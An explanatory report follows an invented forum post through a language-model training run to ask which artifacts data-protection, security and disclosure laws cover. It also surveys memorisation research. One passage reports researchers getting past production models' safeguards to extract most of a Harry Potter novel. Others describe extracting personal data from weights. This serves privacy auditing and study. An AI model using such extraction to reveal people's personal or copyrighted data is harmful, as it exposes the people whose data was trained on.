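# Which artifacts of an AI training run must be governed when data must be deleted

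## What a training run produces and where a person's data goes

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does well on a very large set of examples. Some of those examples contain data about people, and data protection law may later require the developer to delete that data, because a person asks or because a regulator finds that the developer had no right to use it. Deleting a record from a database means finding its rows and removing them. A training run is much harder to search because it leaves behind filtered and encoded copies of the data, logs, saved states of the partly trained model, the finished model, and often other models built from it. Each of these is an artifact, meaning any file or stored state that a training run creates or leaves behind. A company that has to delete one person's records after training on them must determine which artifacts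 to search.

This section follows one invented record through an ordinary training run for a language model with 7 billion adjustable parameters. The record is a post on a music forum: "Selling my cello, call Marta Keller on 555 0142."

### From forum post to training batch

The developer may collect the post itself or buy it from a vendor that scrapes websites, in which case both companies may hold the raw page from the start. Besides the post, the page contains a username, a time, and perhaps a reply in which another user quotes Marta's number in full. A deletion that searches only for the original post's web address will miss this second copy of the number.

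Next, the developer filters the data by removing duplicates and spam, and may try to strip out phone numbers, though a pattern written for one country's format will miss others. This step produces a filtered corpus and by-products such as quality scores, topic labels and rejected documents, which may well include the post. These are derived datasets, meaning data produced from other data or from a model. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure along the chain of companies that build and use a model, that labelling and synthesis can create new personal data by joining facts that nobody had linked before, such as when a label ties the cello advertisement to Marta's other posts.

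The developer then tokenises the corpus. A tokeniser splits text into short pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary, so the post becomes perhaps fifteen integers. A text search for "Keller" will not find them, but anyone who has the vocabulary can turn the integers back into the advertisement. Developers usually store the tokenised corpus as a cache to avoid tokenising the text again.

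Finally, the training program shuffles the examples and groups them into batches. A careful developer keeps a manifest, a record of which examples the run used and in what order. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system designed for later deletion. It separately stores the tokens, an ordered list of example identifiers, a 32-byte log entry for each small batch (including the random seed, learning rate and step number), and the saved states of the model. Many ordinary runs keep less, and their developers may be unable to tell when, or whether, the run used the cello advertisement.

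### What one training step does with the post

A language model is a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that takes in tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers it multiplies by, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They are random at the start of training.

When the program reaches the batch with Marta's post, it feeds in "call Marta Keller on" and checks how much probability the model gave to the next piece of the post, "555". Early in training, that probability is almost zero. The program therefore computes the gradient, a list of the direction and amount to change each of the 7 billion weights to make "555" more likely.

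Normal training does not store a separate gradient for Marta's post. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, an engineering account of a 176-billion-parameter model trained in 2022, gives an example in which four replicas of a model share a batch of 1,024 examples. Each replica processes 256 of them, eight at a time, adding up the gradients as it goes. In this setup, the gradient from Marta's post would be combined with those of seven other texts before it left the processor, and with those of about a thousand others before the weights were updated.

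Each batch produces a somewhat different gradient, so an optimizer smooths the changes to the weights instead of applying each gradient directly. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. It sizes each change by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. These averages are the optimizer state. Marta's post contributes to both, and its share shrinks with every later batch.

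Training can take months, and hardware can fail during that time, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which records the state of the run at one moment. BLOOM's training, for example, took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). To resume properly, the program needs the optimizer state as well as the weights because, as X notes, two runs with equal weights but different Adam averages may develop differently. A checkpoint may also consist of many files. In a sharded checkpoint, according to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, each processor writes its own part of the weights and optimizer state, and no single machine assembles the whole.

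A checkpoint is clean if it was saved before the run first used the post, even as a quotation. If a reply quoting the post appeared in batch 200 and the original appeared in batch 90,000, the last clean checkpoint is the last one saved before batch 200.

Between checkpoints, the developer tests the model and logs the results. Most of these logs are curves and scores, but some contain sample outputs. For example, an engineer might test for memorisation, which is when a model stores information specific to particular training examples. If the engineer enters the prompt "call Marta Keller on" and the model completes it with her phone number, the test log will contain that number in plain text.

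In the chain that Graßhoff and colleagues describe, the developer then releases the model by passing the weights to a distributor, which may pass them to a host, and both may train the model further on their own data. Users type in new personal data, the model's answers may contain personal data from its training, and some companies train on both the inputs and the answers. A descendant model is made from another model by further training, merging or compression, or by training on the other model's outputs. Marta's post may have shaped a descendant model even if that model's maker never held the post.

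### How much of it there is

The finished weights, which are what people usually mean by "the model", are a small part of what a training run writes to disk. The usual accounting comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large training runs into memory, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. At 2 bytes each, 7 billion 16-bit weights take 14 GB. During training, though, the program holds the weights twice. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) explains that the program computes with a 16-bit copy while the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy, from which the program makes a new 16-bit copy at each step. The master copy is 32-bit because the updates are often so small that a 16-bit number would round them away. The Adam optimizer also keeps two 32-bit averages for each weight.

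| Part of a full checkpoint | Bytes per weight | For 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of past gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 14 | 98 GB |

The current gradient takes another 2 bytes per weight in working memory, bringing the total to the 16 bytes that engineers often quote. Checkpoints normally omit the gradient because the next batch replaces it. Some developers also omit the 16-bit copy of the weights, since they can recreate it from the master copy.

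Hugging Face lists a full BLOOM checkpoint at 2.3 TB and the 16-bit weights alone at 329 GB, again a ratio of about seven to one. (The figures seem to be in binary units, which would explain why the second is slightly less than two bytes for each of BLOOM's 176 billion weights.) If the developer of the 7-billion-weight model keeps fifty full checkpoints, it has 4.9 TB of saved states in addition to the 14 GB release. That volume gives developers a reason to delete most old checkpoints, though a checkpoint's size doesn't show how much of Marta's post survives in it.

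### What the law asks for

In Europe, Marta's claim would rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name next to a phone number. Processing covers almost anything done with such data, including storing it, so the GDPR applies to a forgotten checkpoint on an archive disk if the checkpoint contains personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, whether information is anonymous depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

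The controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data. Here the controller is the developer, and probably also any company that trains the model further for its own purposes. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud provider typically does. Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that enforces the rules.

These definitions have been under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the concept of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that this position keeps the existing definition. Parliament still had to agree on its position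 before the three institutions could start negotiating.

Article 17 contains the right to erasure. A person can require the controller to erase her data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- she withdraws the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal ground supports it;
- she objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (for direct marketing, the objection alone is enough);
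- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from her as a child.

Marta never consented to anything, so she would most likely object or argue that the scraping was unlawful.

The right to erasure does not apply to the extent that the controller needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also does not apply to archiving, research or statistics if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. This last exception requires the separate safeguards of Article 89, and a company selling a chatbot would have to show that its work counts as research to rely on it. According to Graßhoff and colleagues' summary of Articles 17 and 19, a controller that must erase data must also notify any recipients it passed the data to, unless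 this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it.

The duty to erase in Article 17 applies to personal data wherever the controller has it, and the article does not mention models or files. Article 4 lists erasure as a form of processing but does not define it. So for each artifact, one has to ask exactly what connects it to Marta's post.

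### Copy, recoverable information and influence

Some artifacts contain a copy of the post: the raw page, the filtered corpus, the tokenised cache, the backups of all three, and the test log that happened to record it. Encoded text still counts as a copy if a known rule can reverse the encoding. Finding and removing copies is tedious but straightforward. The company searches the artifacts, decodes them where necessary, and deletes the copies.

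The post may instead be recoverable from an artifact that contains no ordinary copy of it. Searching the 14 GB of weights will not find "555 0142", but the right prompt may produce it. Getting training data out in this way is called extraction. Whether it succeeds depends on who tries and what access they have. An engineer with the weights, the optimizer state and the manifest has more options than a person with only a chat window. Recoverability should therefore be tested, though a failed attempt to extract the post shows only that one method failed.

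Marta's post may also have merely influenced an artifact, meaning the artifact would have come out differently had she never written it. This is true of every checkpoint after her batch, the final weights, and everything derived from them. Influence is a very weak condition, since even the way examples are left out can change the weights. X compared two ways of leaving the same examples out of a training run on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. One blanked their places in the batches, and the other packed the remaining examples into new batches. The two methods produced different weights in all four deletion patterns tested, although neither trained on the omitted examples. A duty to delete everything the data influenced could require deleting a whole model because of one stray advertisement, but ignoring influence entirely would let a company keep any advantage it gained from data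 it had no right to use.

If an artifact contains a copy of someone's data, the data can be recovered from it, and if data can be recovered from an artifact, the data influenced it, unless the match is a coincidence. The reverse doesn't hold, because data can influence an artifact without being recoverable and can be recoverable without being stored as a copy. Graßhoff and colleagues stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data. It may retain nothing of a particular example, because its capacity is limited and the sampling is random, and it may produce facts that were never in the data. So a manifest showing that the run used Marta's post does not prove that the weights hold her number, and a model that outputs a phone number for Marta Keller may have made it up. The same artifact can also relate differently to different people's data, since a phone number that appeared on a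 hundred pages may be recoverable from the weights when one that appeared once is not.

### The inventory

| Artifact | Contents | Usual holder | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | Page as scraped, with username and time | Vendor, developer | Years; later models reuse it |
| Filtered corpus, labels, rejected documents | Cleaned text, scores, tags | Developer | As long as the raw data |
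| Tokenised cache | The text as integers | Developer, on its own or rented storage | The run, often longer |
| Manifest and batch log | Identifiers, order, seeds | Developer, if anyone | Varies widely |
| Activations and gradients | Intermediate results for the current batch | Processor memory | Seconds, unless somebody saves them |
| Optimizer state | Running averages of past gradients and their squares | Processor memory, full checkpoints | The run, then as long as the checkpoint |
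| Intermediate checkpoints | Weights, usually with optimizer state | Developer, cloud provider | Days for most, years for selected ones |
| Training and test logs | Scores, sometimes sample outputs | Developer, tracking service | Months to years |
| Final weights | Learned numbers only | Developer, hosts, anyone who downloads them | The product's life; indefinite once public |
| Usage logs and service caches | Prompts, answers, stored intermediate results | Host | Minutes to years |
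| Synthetic data and descendant models | Outputs of the model, or weights built on it | Often third parties | Outside the developer's control |
| Backups | Any of the above | Developer, cloud provider | Set by a backup schedule |

The last two columns describe common practices, and individual developers depart from them. The training software partly determines where checkpoints are stored. According to AWS's *Checkpointing using SMP*, one common method of splitting a run across processors has to write its checkpoints to a shared network file system, and on AWS's service this is typically storage the customer rents from Amazon. Some developers publish material that others would delete. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the announcement of a small open model, promised the training logs and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, uploaded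 a full checkpoint from step 95,000, including the optimizer state. The 2.51 TB upload, *bloom-optimizer-states*, was still publicly available more than three years later.

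## What security and disclosure rules mean by "the model"

The developer that has to delete Marta's post may also have to protect its models from theft and publish information about how it trained them. The laws that impose these duties have little to do with personal data, but they matter for deletion because a company may have built its inventory around one of them and believe it knows where "the model" is. One law protects only the weights, while another treats every version since training began as the model. None of these laws mentions the optimizer state by name.

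### The AI Act's indirect definition

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the makers of AI models and of AI systems, but it defines only the system. Article 3(63) comes closest to defining a model. It defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks, but leaves "AI model" unexplained. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes models as "essential components of AI systems" (in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot's model is therefore everything except the interface and other additions, but the recital doesn't list what that includes.

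Other lawmakers have left the same gap. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Most of the official definitions derive from work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose 2024 memorandum contains five different notions of a model. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them. Under that definition, the weights in every checkpoint would be part of the model, but the optimizer state, the training data and the logs would not.

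By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the word "in a broad sense". A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it learns from the bulk of its data, and includes anything the provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market) does to it afterwards. So a half-trained checkpoint, the released version and a later fine-tuned version are all one model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still listed them among the current guidance in August 2026.

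A different test applies when another company does the training. Recital 97 says models may be "fine-tuned into new models" but doesn't specify when this happens. Under the Commission's indicative test, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for the most powerful class of models, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The new provider has to document only its own modification and the data used for it.

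Under this approach, whether a model is still "the same" after further training depends on who trains it. If the original developer fine-tunes its model on a million new documents, it still has the same model, however much computing power it uses. If a customer runs the same program on the same documents, the result may be a new model with a new provider, even if every weight is identical. How computing power is counted also depends on how a model was derived. A company that merges two sets of weights must count the computing power used to produce both, but a company that trains a small model on a larger one's outputs need not count what was used to train the larger one.

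### Security rules

Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model with 7 billion weights that learned from Marta's post would exceed that threshold only after training on about 240 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold based on their capabilities or market impact, but memorised phone numbers are not the kind of evidence this test is designed to assess.

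For models that do qualify, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and, as worded on activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, "the physical infrastructure of the model", but it names no files. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends the protection across the entire model lifecycle and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". It is the only one of the security texts that lists training data as something to protect. Because it does so as an example of how to prevent misuse and theft of the model, it would be a stretch to read it as making the data part of the model.

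The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety and security chapter. The glossary defines a model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk and adds that one model may have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes. The detailed measures, however, apply to "unreleased model parameters". Signatories commit to encrypting these parameters, limiting who can access them, and keeping an internal registry of every device and location that stores them. The registry should include old checkpoints, which would help anyone who later has to find and delete them.

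The code uses one looser phrase in its glossary, which defines exfiltration as unauthorised access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets of a model" but does not define associated assets. Optimizer state seems a fair candidate, since a full checkpoint stores it with the weights and it helps whoever holds it to continue the run. But the measures on encryption and on the registry mention only parameters, so a signatory could leave optimizer state out of both and reasonably argue that it had complied.

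The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the model's parameters for download or securely deletes them. It never applies to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

California's SB 53 is narrower and more exact. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the security provision to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is "adjusted through training" and "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Its definition of an artificial intelligence model is much less useful.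 That definition begins "an engineered or machine-based system", the same wording that California's training-data law uses for artificial intelligence in general. The weight is the only artifact that SB 53 defines.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted separately from the data protection proposals, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed duties for high-risk systems but, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back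 nothing that already applied.

### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules cover more of the training data than security rules do, but they usually require only a description of it. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, including "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Under Annex XI, this documentation must also cover the origin of the data, how the provider cleaned and filtered it, and the number of data points. The provider must also publish a summary of its training content and give information to companies that build on the model.

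The Commission's July 2025 template for that summary is organised by source: public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, most providers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. A small music forum could easily fall below that cutoff, and Marta would then learn nothing about her post from the summary. None of this documentation has to include a checkpoint, an optimizer state or a record of which example went into which batch.

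Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties if, among other conditions, they publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and usage. That is the closest the Act comes to listing what someone needs to have a model, and the list includes neither data nor training state. The exemption does not cover the training summary because, as the European Commission points out, publishing a model need not reveal much about its data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

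These rules barely cover logs. The technical documentation includes evaluation results but not the underlying test logs. For models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, receive at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an engineer tested such a model for memorisation and it completed a prompt with Marta's number, that number could end up in a report to the regulator.

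California's AB 2013 covers only data and does not name weights, checkpoints or logs. Digital Policy Alert records that it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of each system. The summary must include whether the datasets contain personal information, whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and when the developer first used them. The law counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training, so it also covers datasets used only to evaluate a model.

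The date of first use could help with a deletion. If a developer began to use a forum dataset on 3 March, its February checkpoints were not trained on that dataset, though another dataset may contain the reply that quotes Marta's number. It is unclear how finely a developer must divide its data. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" and "datasets" as any item used for training. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law as unconstitutionally vague, partly because it does not define "datasets" or "data point", according to the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*.

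In the table below, "implied" means that an artifact fits the wording of a rule that does not name it.

| Artifact | AI Act, Article 55 and recital 115 | Code of Practice | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Named in the recital | Named until release | Named until release | Number and architecture described | Omitted |
| Weights in checkpoints | Implied by "lifecycle" | Implied | Implied | Omitted | Omitted |
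| Optimizer state | Omitted | Possibly an "associated asset" | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Training datasets | Named in the recital | Checked for tampering | Omitted | Summarised | Summarised |
| Test logs | Omitted | Samples sent to the AI Office | Omitted | Results described | Omitted |

### A checkpoint stolen near the end of training

Suppose a large developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and a thief copies a full checkpoint when the run is 95% complete. By then the run has used 1.9 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the thresholds in both the AI Act and SB 53. More than half of the stolen data is optimizer state, which takes up 8 of the 14 bytes per weight in a full checkpoint.

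Under the AI Act, the developer might argue that it has no general-purpose model yet, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This argument is hard to sustain for a commercial run under the Commission's reading, in which the lifecycle starts with pre-training and a developer may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training is complete. The argument is stronger if the developer abandons the model after the theft, because a provider is by definition a company that places a model on the market. No court has settled the point. The argument is weaker for a signatory to the Code of Practice, which expressly covers development before a model's release.

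SB 53 covers the stolen weights because they changed during training, they determine outputs, and nobody has released them. The optimizer averages also changed during training, but they fall outside the definition because they aren't used to turn an input into an output. This makes little difference if someone steals the whole checkpoint, which includes the weights. It would matter if the developer stored the optimizer files separately, which sharded checkpoints make easy, and protected only the files its lawyers had identified as weights.

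The reporting duties differ more sharply. The European Commission requires providers to report the exfiltration of model parameters as a serious incident in itself. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone stole the weights and searched them for phone numbers without causing death or injury, this provision would not require a report.

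Now suppose nothing was stolen, and the developer finishes the run and releases the final weights for download. The 95% checkpoint is still on an archive disk. Under the Code of Practice, the security commitment for "the model" ends with the release, and the checkpoint would probably be less capable than the released model anyway. SB 53 is less clear because it does not define "unreleased". Read literally, it still protects the checkpoint, whose weights differ from the final ones and have not been published. The code's rule is sensible for theft, since there is little reason to steal an earlier version of a published model. But if the checkpoint holds information about a person that later training overwrote, the code stops protecting it just when the developer has the least commercial reason to guard it.

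### An adapter file

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a larger model does. It cannot produce text without that model. In the common method called low-rank adaptation, the base model's weights stay fixed. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights in the base model, the program trains two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, multiplies them together and adds the result to the original. The original table holds almost 17 million numbers, and the two thin ones hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An adapter for 128 such tables takes up about 17 MB, compared with 14 GB for the whole 7-billion-weight model.

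Suppose an online marketplace for musical instruments trains an adapter on 20,000 customer messages, one of which contains Marta's number. At 500 tokens a message, the training takes roughly 4 × 10^17 operations. If the original training run took 10^23, the marketplace would have to do about 80,000 times as much training to pass the European Commission's threshold of one third of the original compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes passing this threshold as exceptional. The marketplace therefore does not become a provider under the AI Act and does not have to publish a summary of the messages. The original provider, which has probably never seen the messages, does not have to publish one either.

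That last point changes if the marketplace trained the adapter through the original provider's online service. The adapter may then be stored on the provider's servers, and the Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the provider counts as the modifier, the adapter and the customer messages become part of the lifecycle of the provider's model.

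AB 2013, by contrast, treats a company that fine-tunes a generative AI system for the public as a developer if the change materially affects how the system functions or performs. If the marketplace offers Californians a chatbot that meets this test, it must disclose the dataset behind the adapter and whether that dataset contains personal information. California's disclosure law therefore suits this file better than the EU's does, even though it doesn't mention weights.

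The security rules almost certainly do not cover this adapter. Its numbers fit most of SB 53's definition of a model weight, because they come from training and help determine outputs. But the definition also requires them to be "in a frontier model", and a 7-billion-weight base is almost certainly not one. Article 55 does not apply either, because the model was trained with too little computing power. If the same adapter belonged to a frontier developer and modified its largest model, both laws would probably cover it, at least once someone had loaded it. It is doubtful that SB 53 covers the file by itself, since a lawyer could argue that a parameter in a file is not yet in a model.

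### Capability and personal data

The security rules treat the two cases this way because their purpose is to stop people from acquiring a dangerous capability. For that purpose, it is reasonable to rank artifacts by how much of the capability they carry. Nearly finished weights come first, while an adapter without its base, or a checkpoint from the first week, matters much less. Once an artifact is publicly released, protecting it from theft no longer serves this purpose because anyone can download it.

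None of those rankings holds for Marta. Her post was in the training data for both the base model, which trained on trillions of tokens, and the adapter, which trained on only 20,000 messages. This doesn't prove that the adapter memorised her post, but it makes the adapter the more obvious place to look. If the base model is public, anyone who obtains the adapter has everything needed to run it. The test log contains her number in plain text, but it has no capability and SB 53 omits it. Releasing the weights makes her position worse, because everyone who downloads them can try to extract her number, and no one can recall the copies.

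A definition built around personal data has the opposite gap, since it can miss a dangerous model. Sun and colleagues quote the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, describing a model's parameters as holding the patterns found in the personal data used to train it. A model trained only on protein sequences might help someone make a weapon, but it holds no personal data. Similarly, if the run first used Marta's post at the 97% mark, the stolen 95% checkpoint contains almost all of the model's capability and none of her data. It would be a serious matter under Article 55 but irrelevant to her erasure request.

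Companies can also use the ambiguity to their advantage. Clearview AI built a facial recognition service on up to three billion images. According to Sun and colleagues, it told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of embeddings, the lists of numbers the service uses to compare faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. Even under Clearview's definition of a model, the database still contains embeddings of people's faces.

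A developer therefore can't determine what it must delete just by complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines do not require providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must instead disclose and justify the omission. But the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and expressly exclude other EU laws, so they do not remove any right to erasure Marta has under the GDPR.

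## What finished weights retain of their training data

The finished weights contain no readable copy of Marta's post, but her number may still be recoverable from them. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence to 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered personal details word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product with safeguards. Research has since turned to how much text a model keeps, which texts, and what counts as proof that it kept them.

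### How much could fit

A model's size limits how much it can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured that limit by training small models on random strings. A model can predict ordinary text partly from grammar and stock phrases it learned from other examples, but it can predict a random string better than chance only by storing at least part of it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing it down took 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives a string a probability of 2^-100, someone with the model needs only 100 more bits to reconstruct the string, so the model has stored the other 604.

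The total information stored about all the strings grew with the amount of training data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives it about 0.002 bits per token. If the model divided its capacity evenly, the fifteen or so tokens of Marta's post would get 0.03 bits, which is not enough to store even one digit of a phone number. Her full seven-digit number takes 23 bits.

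The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. The largest model in the random-string experiments had 20 million weights, so applying the result to 8 billion is a 400-fold extrapolation. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on synthetic facts. Even at the highest of these estimates, the model can keep only a small fraction of its training data, because the 15 trillion tokens take up about 7 TB, roughly 2,000 times its capacity.

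But models don't divide their capacity evenly among texts. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, and good compression reduces English to roughly one bit per character, so the whole novel would take about 34 kB, or a hundred-thousandth of 3.6 GB. A model that stores an average of 0.002 bits per token could hold thousands of complete novels if it keeps almost nothing of most other texts.

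Repetition strongly affects which texts a model retains. Each time a text appears in training, the gradient adjusts the weights towards reproducing it, but later batches may undo the effect of a single appearance. *Hubble* (2025) tested this by training models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights with planted biographies, book passages and other text. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A password that appeared once left a stronger trace in a model trained on a small corpus than in one trained on a large corpus.

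A model can learn to continue "Selling my" from thousands of other advertisements, but none of them helps it predict unusual content like 555 0142. If it gives those digits a high probability after Marta's name, it has almost certainly stored something specific to her.

### Whole books

The usual extraction test gives a model the first half of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the second half exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the probability that the model will do so. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so a model that gives every correct token 90% has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. The paper counts a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%. It applies the test to 14 models whose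 weights anyone can download, starting a new passage about every ten characters through 200 books.

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several companies have used for training. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised about 0.6% of Books3 passages on average, but the share varied hugely between books. The table shows what share of each of two novels lies within passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

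| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
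| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations met the cut-off. In one 2025 novel, all the remaining passages had probabilities at least a trillion times below it. Lucky guessing therefore can't explain the *Harry Potter* result. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

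Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four such models. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of one *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to circumvent safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. The main part of the run cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Because the settings differed, the results can't be used to rank the four companies.

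Famous books are an extreme case because the web is full of copies and quotations of them, whereas Marta's number appears only in one post and one reply. The passages of *Beloved* that several companies' models had memorised, for example, were well-known quotations with many duplicates online.

### What extraction and membership inference prove

Extraction is good evidence that a model contains a text, provided the model couldn't have guessed it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of guessing. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When the model had to complete ten tokens, it exactly matched 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% on the newer ones, so guessing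 could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a match of that length much stronger evidence that the model contains the text.

This problem is acute for Marta because a phone number is short. The developer could run a fair test with the same method by entering "call Marta Keller on" and computing the probability of her real number and of 999 invented ones in the same format. The invented numbers would share her local prefix if the model might guess it. If hers scored highest, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 1,000. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to finished models, using identifiers already in the training data to build a comparison set without retraining.

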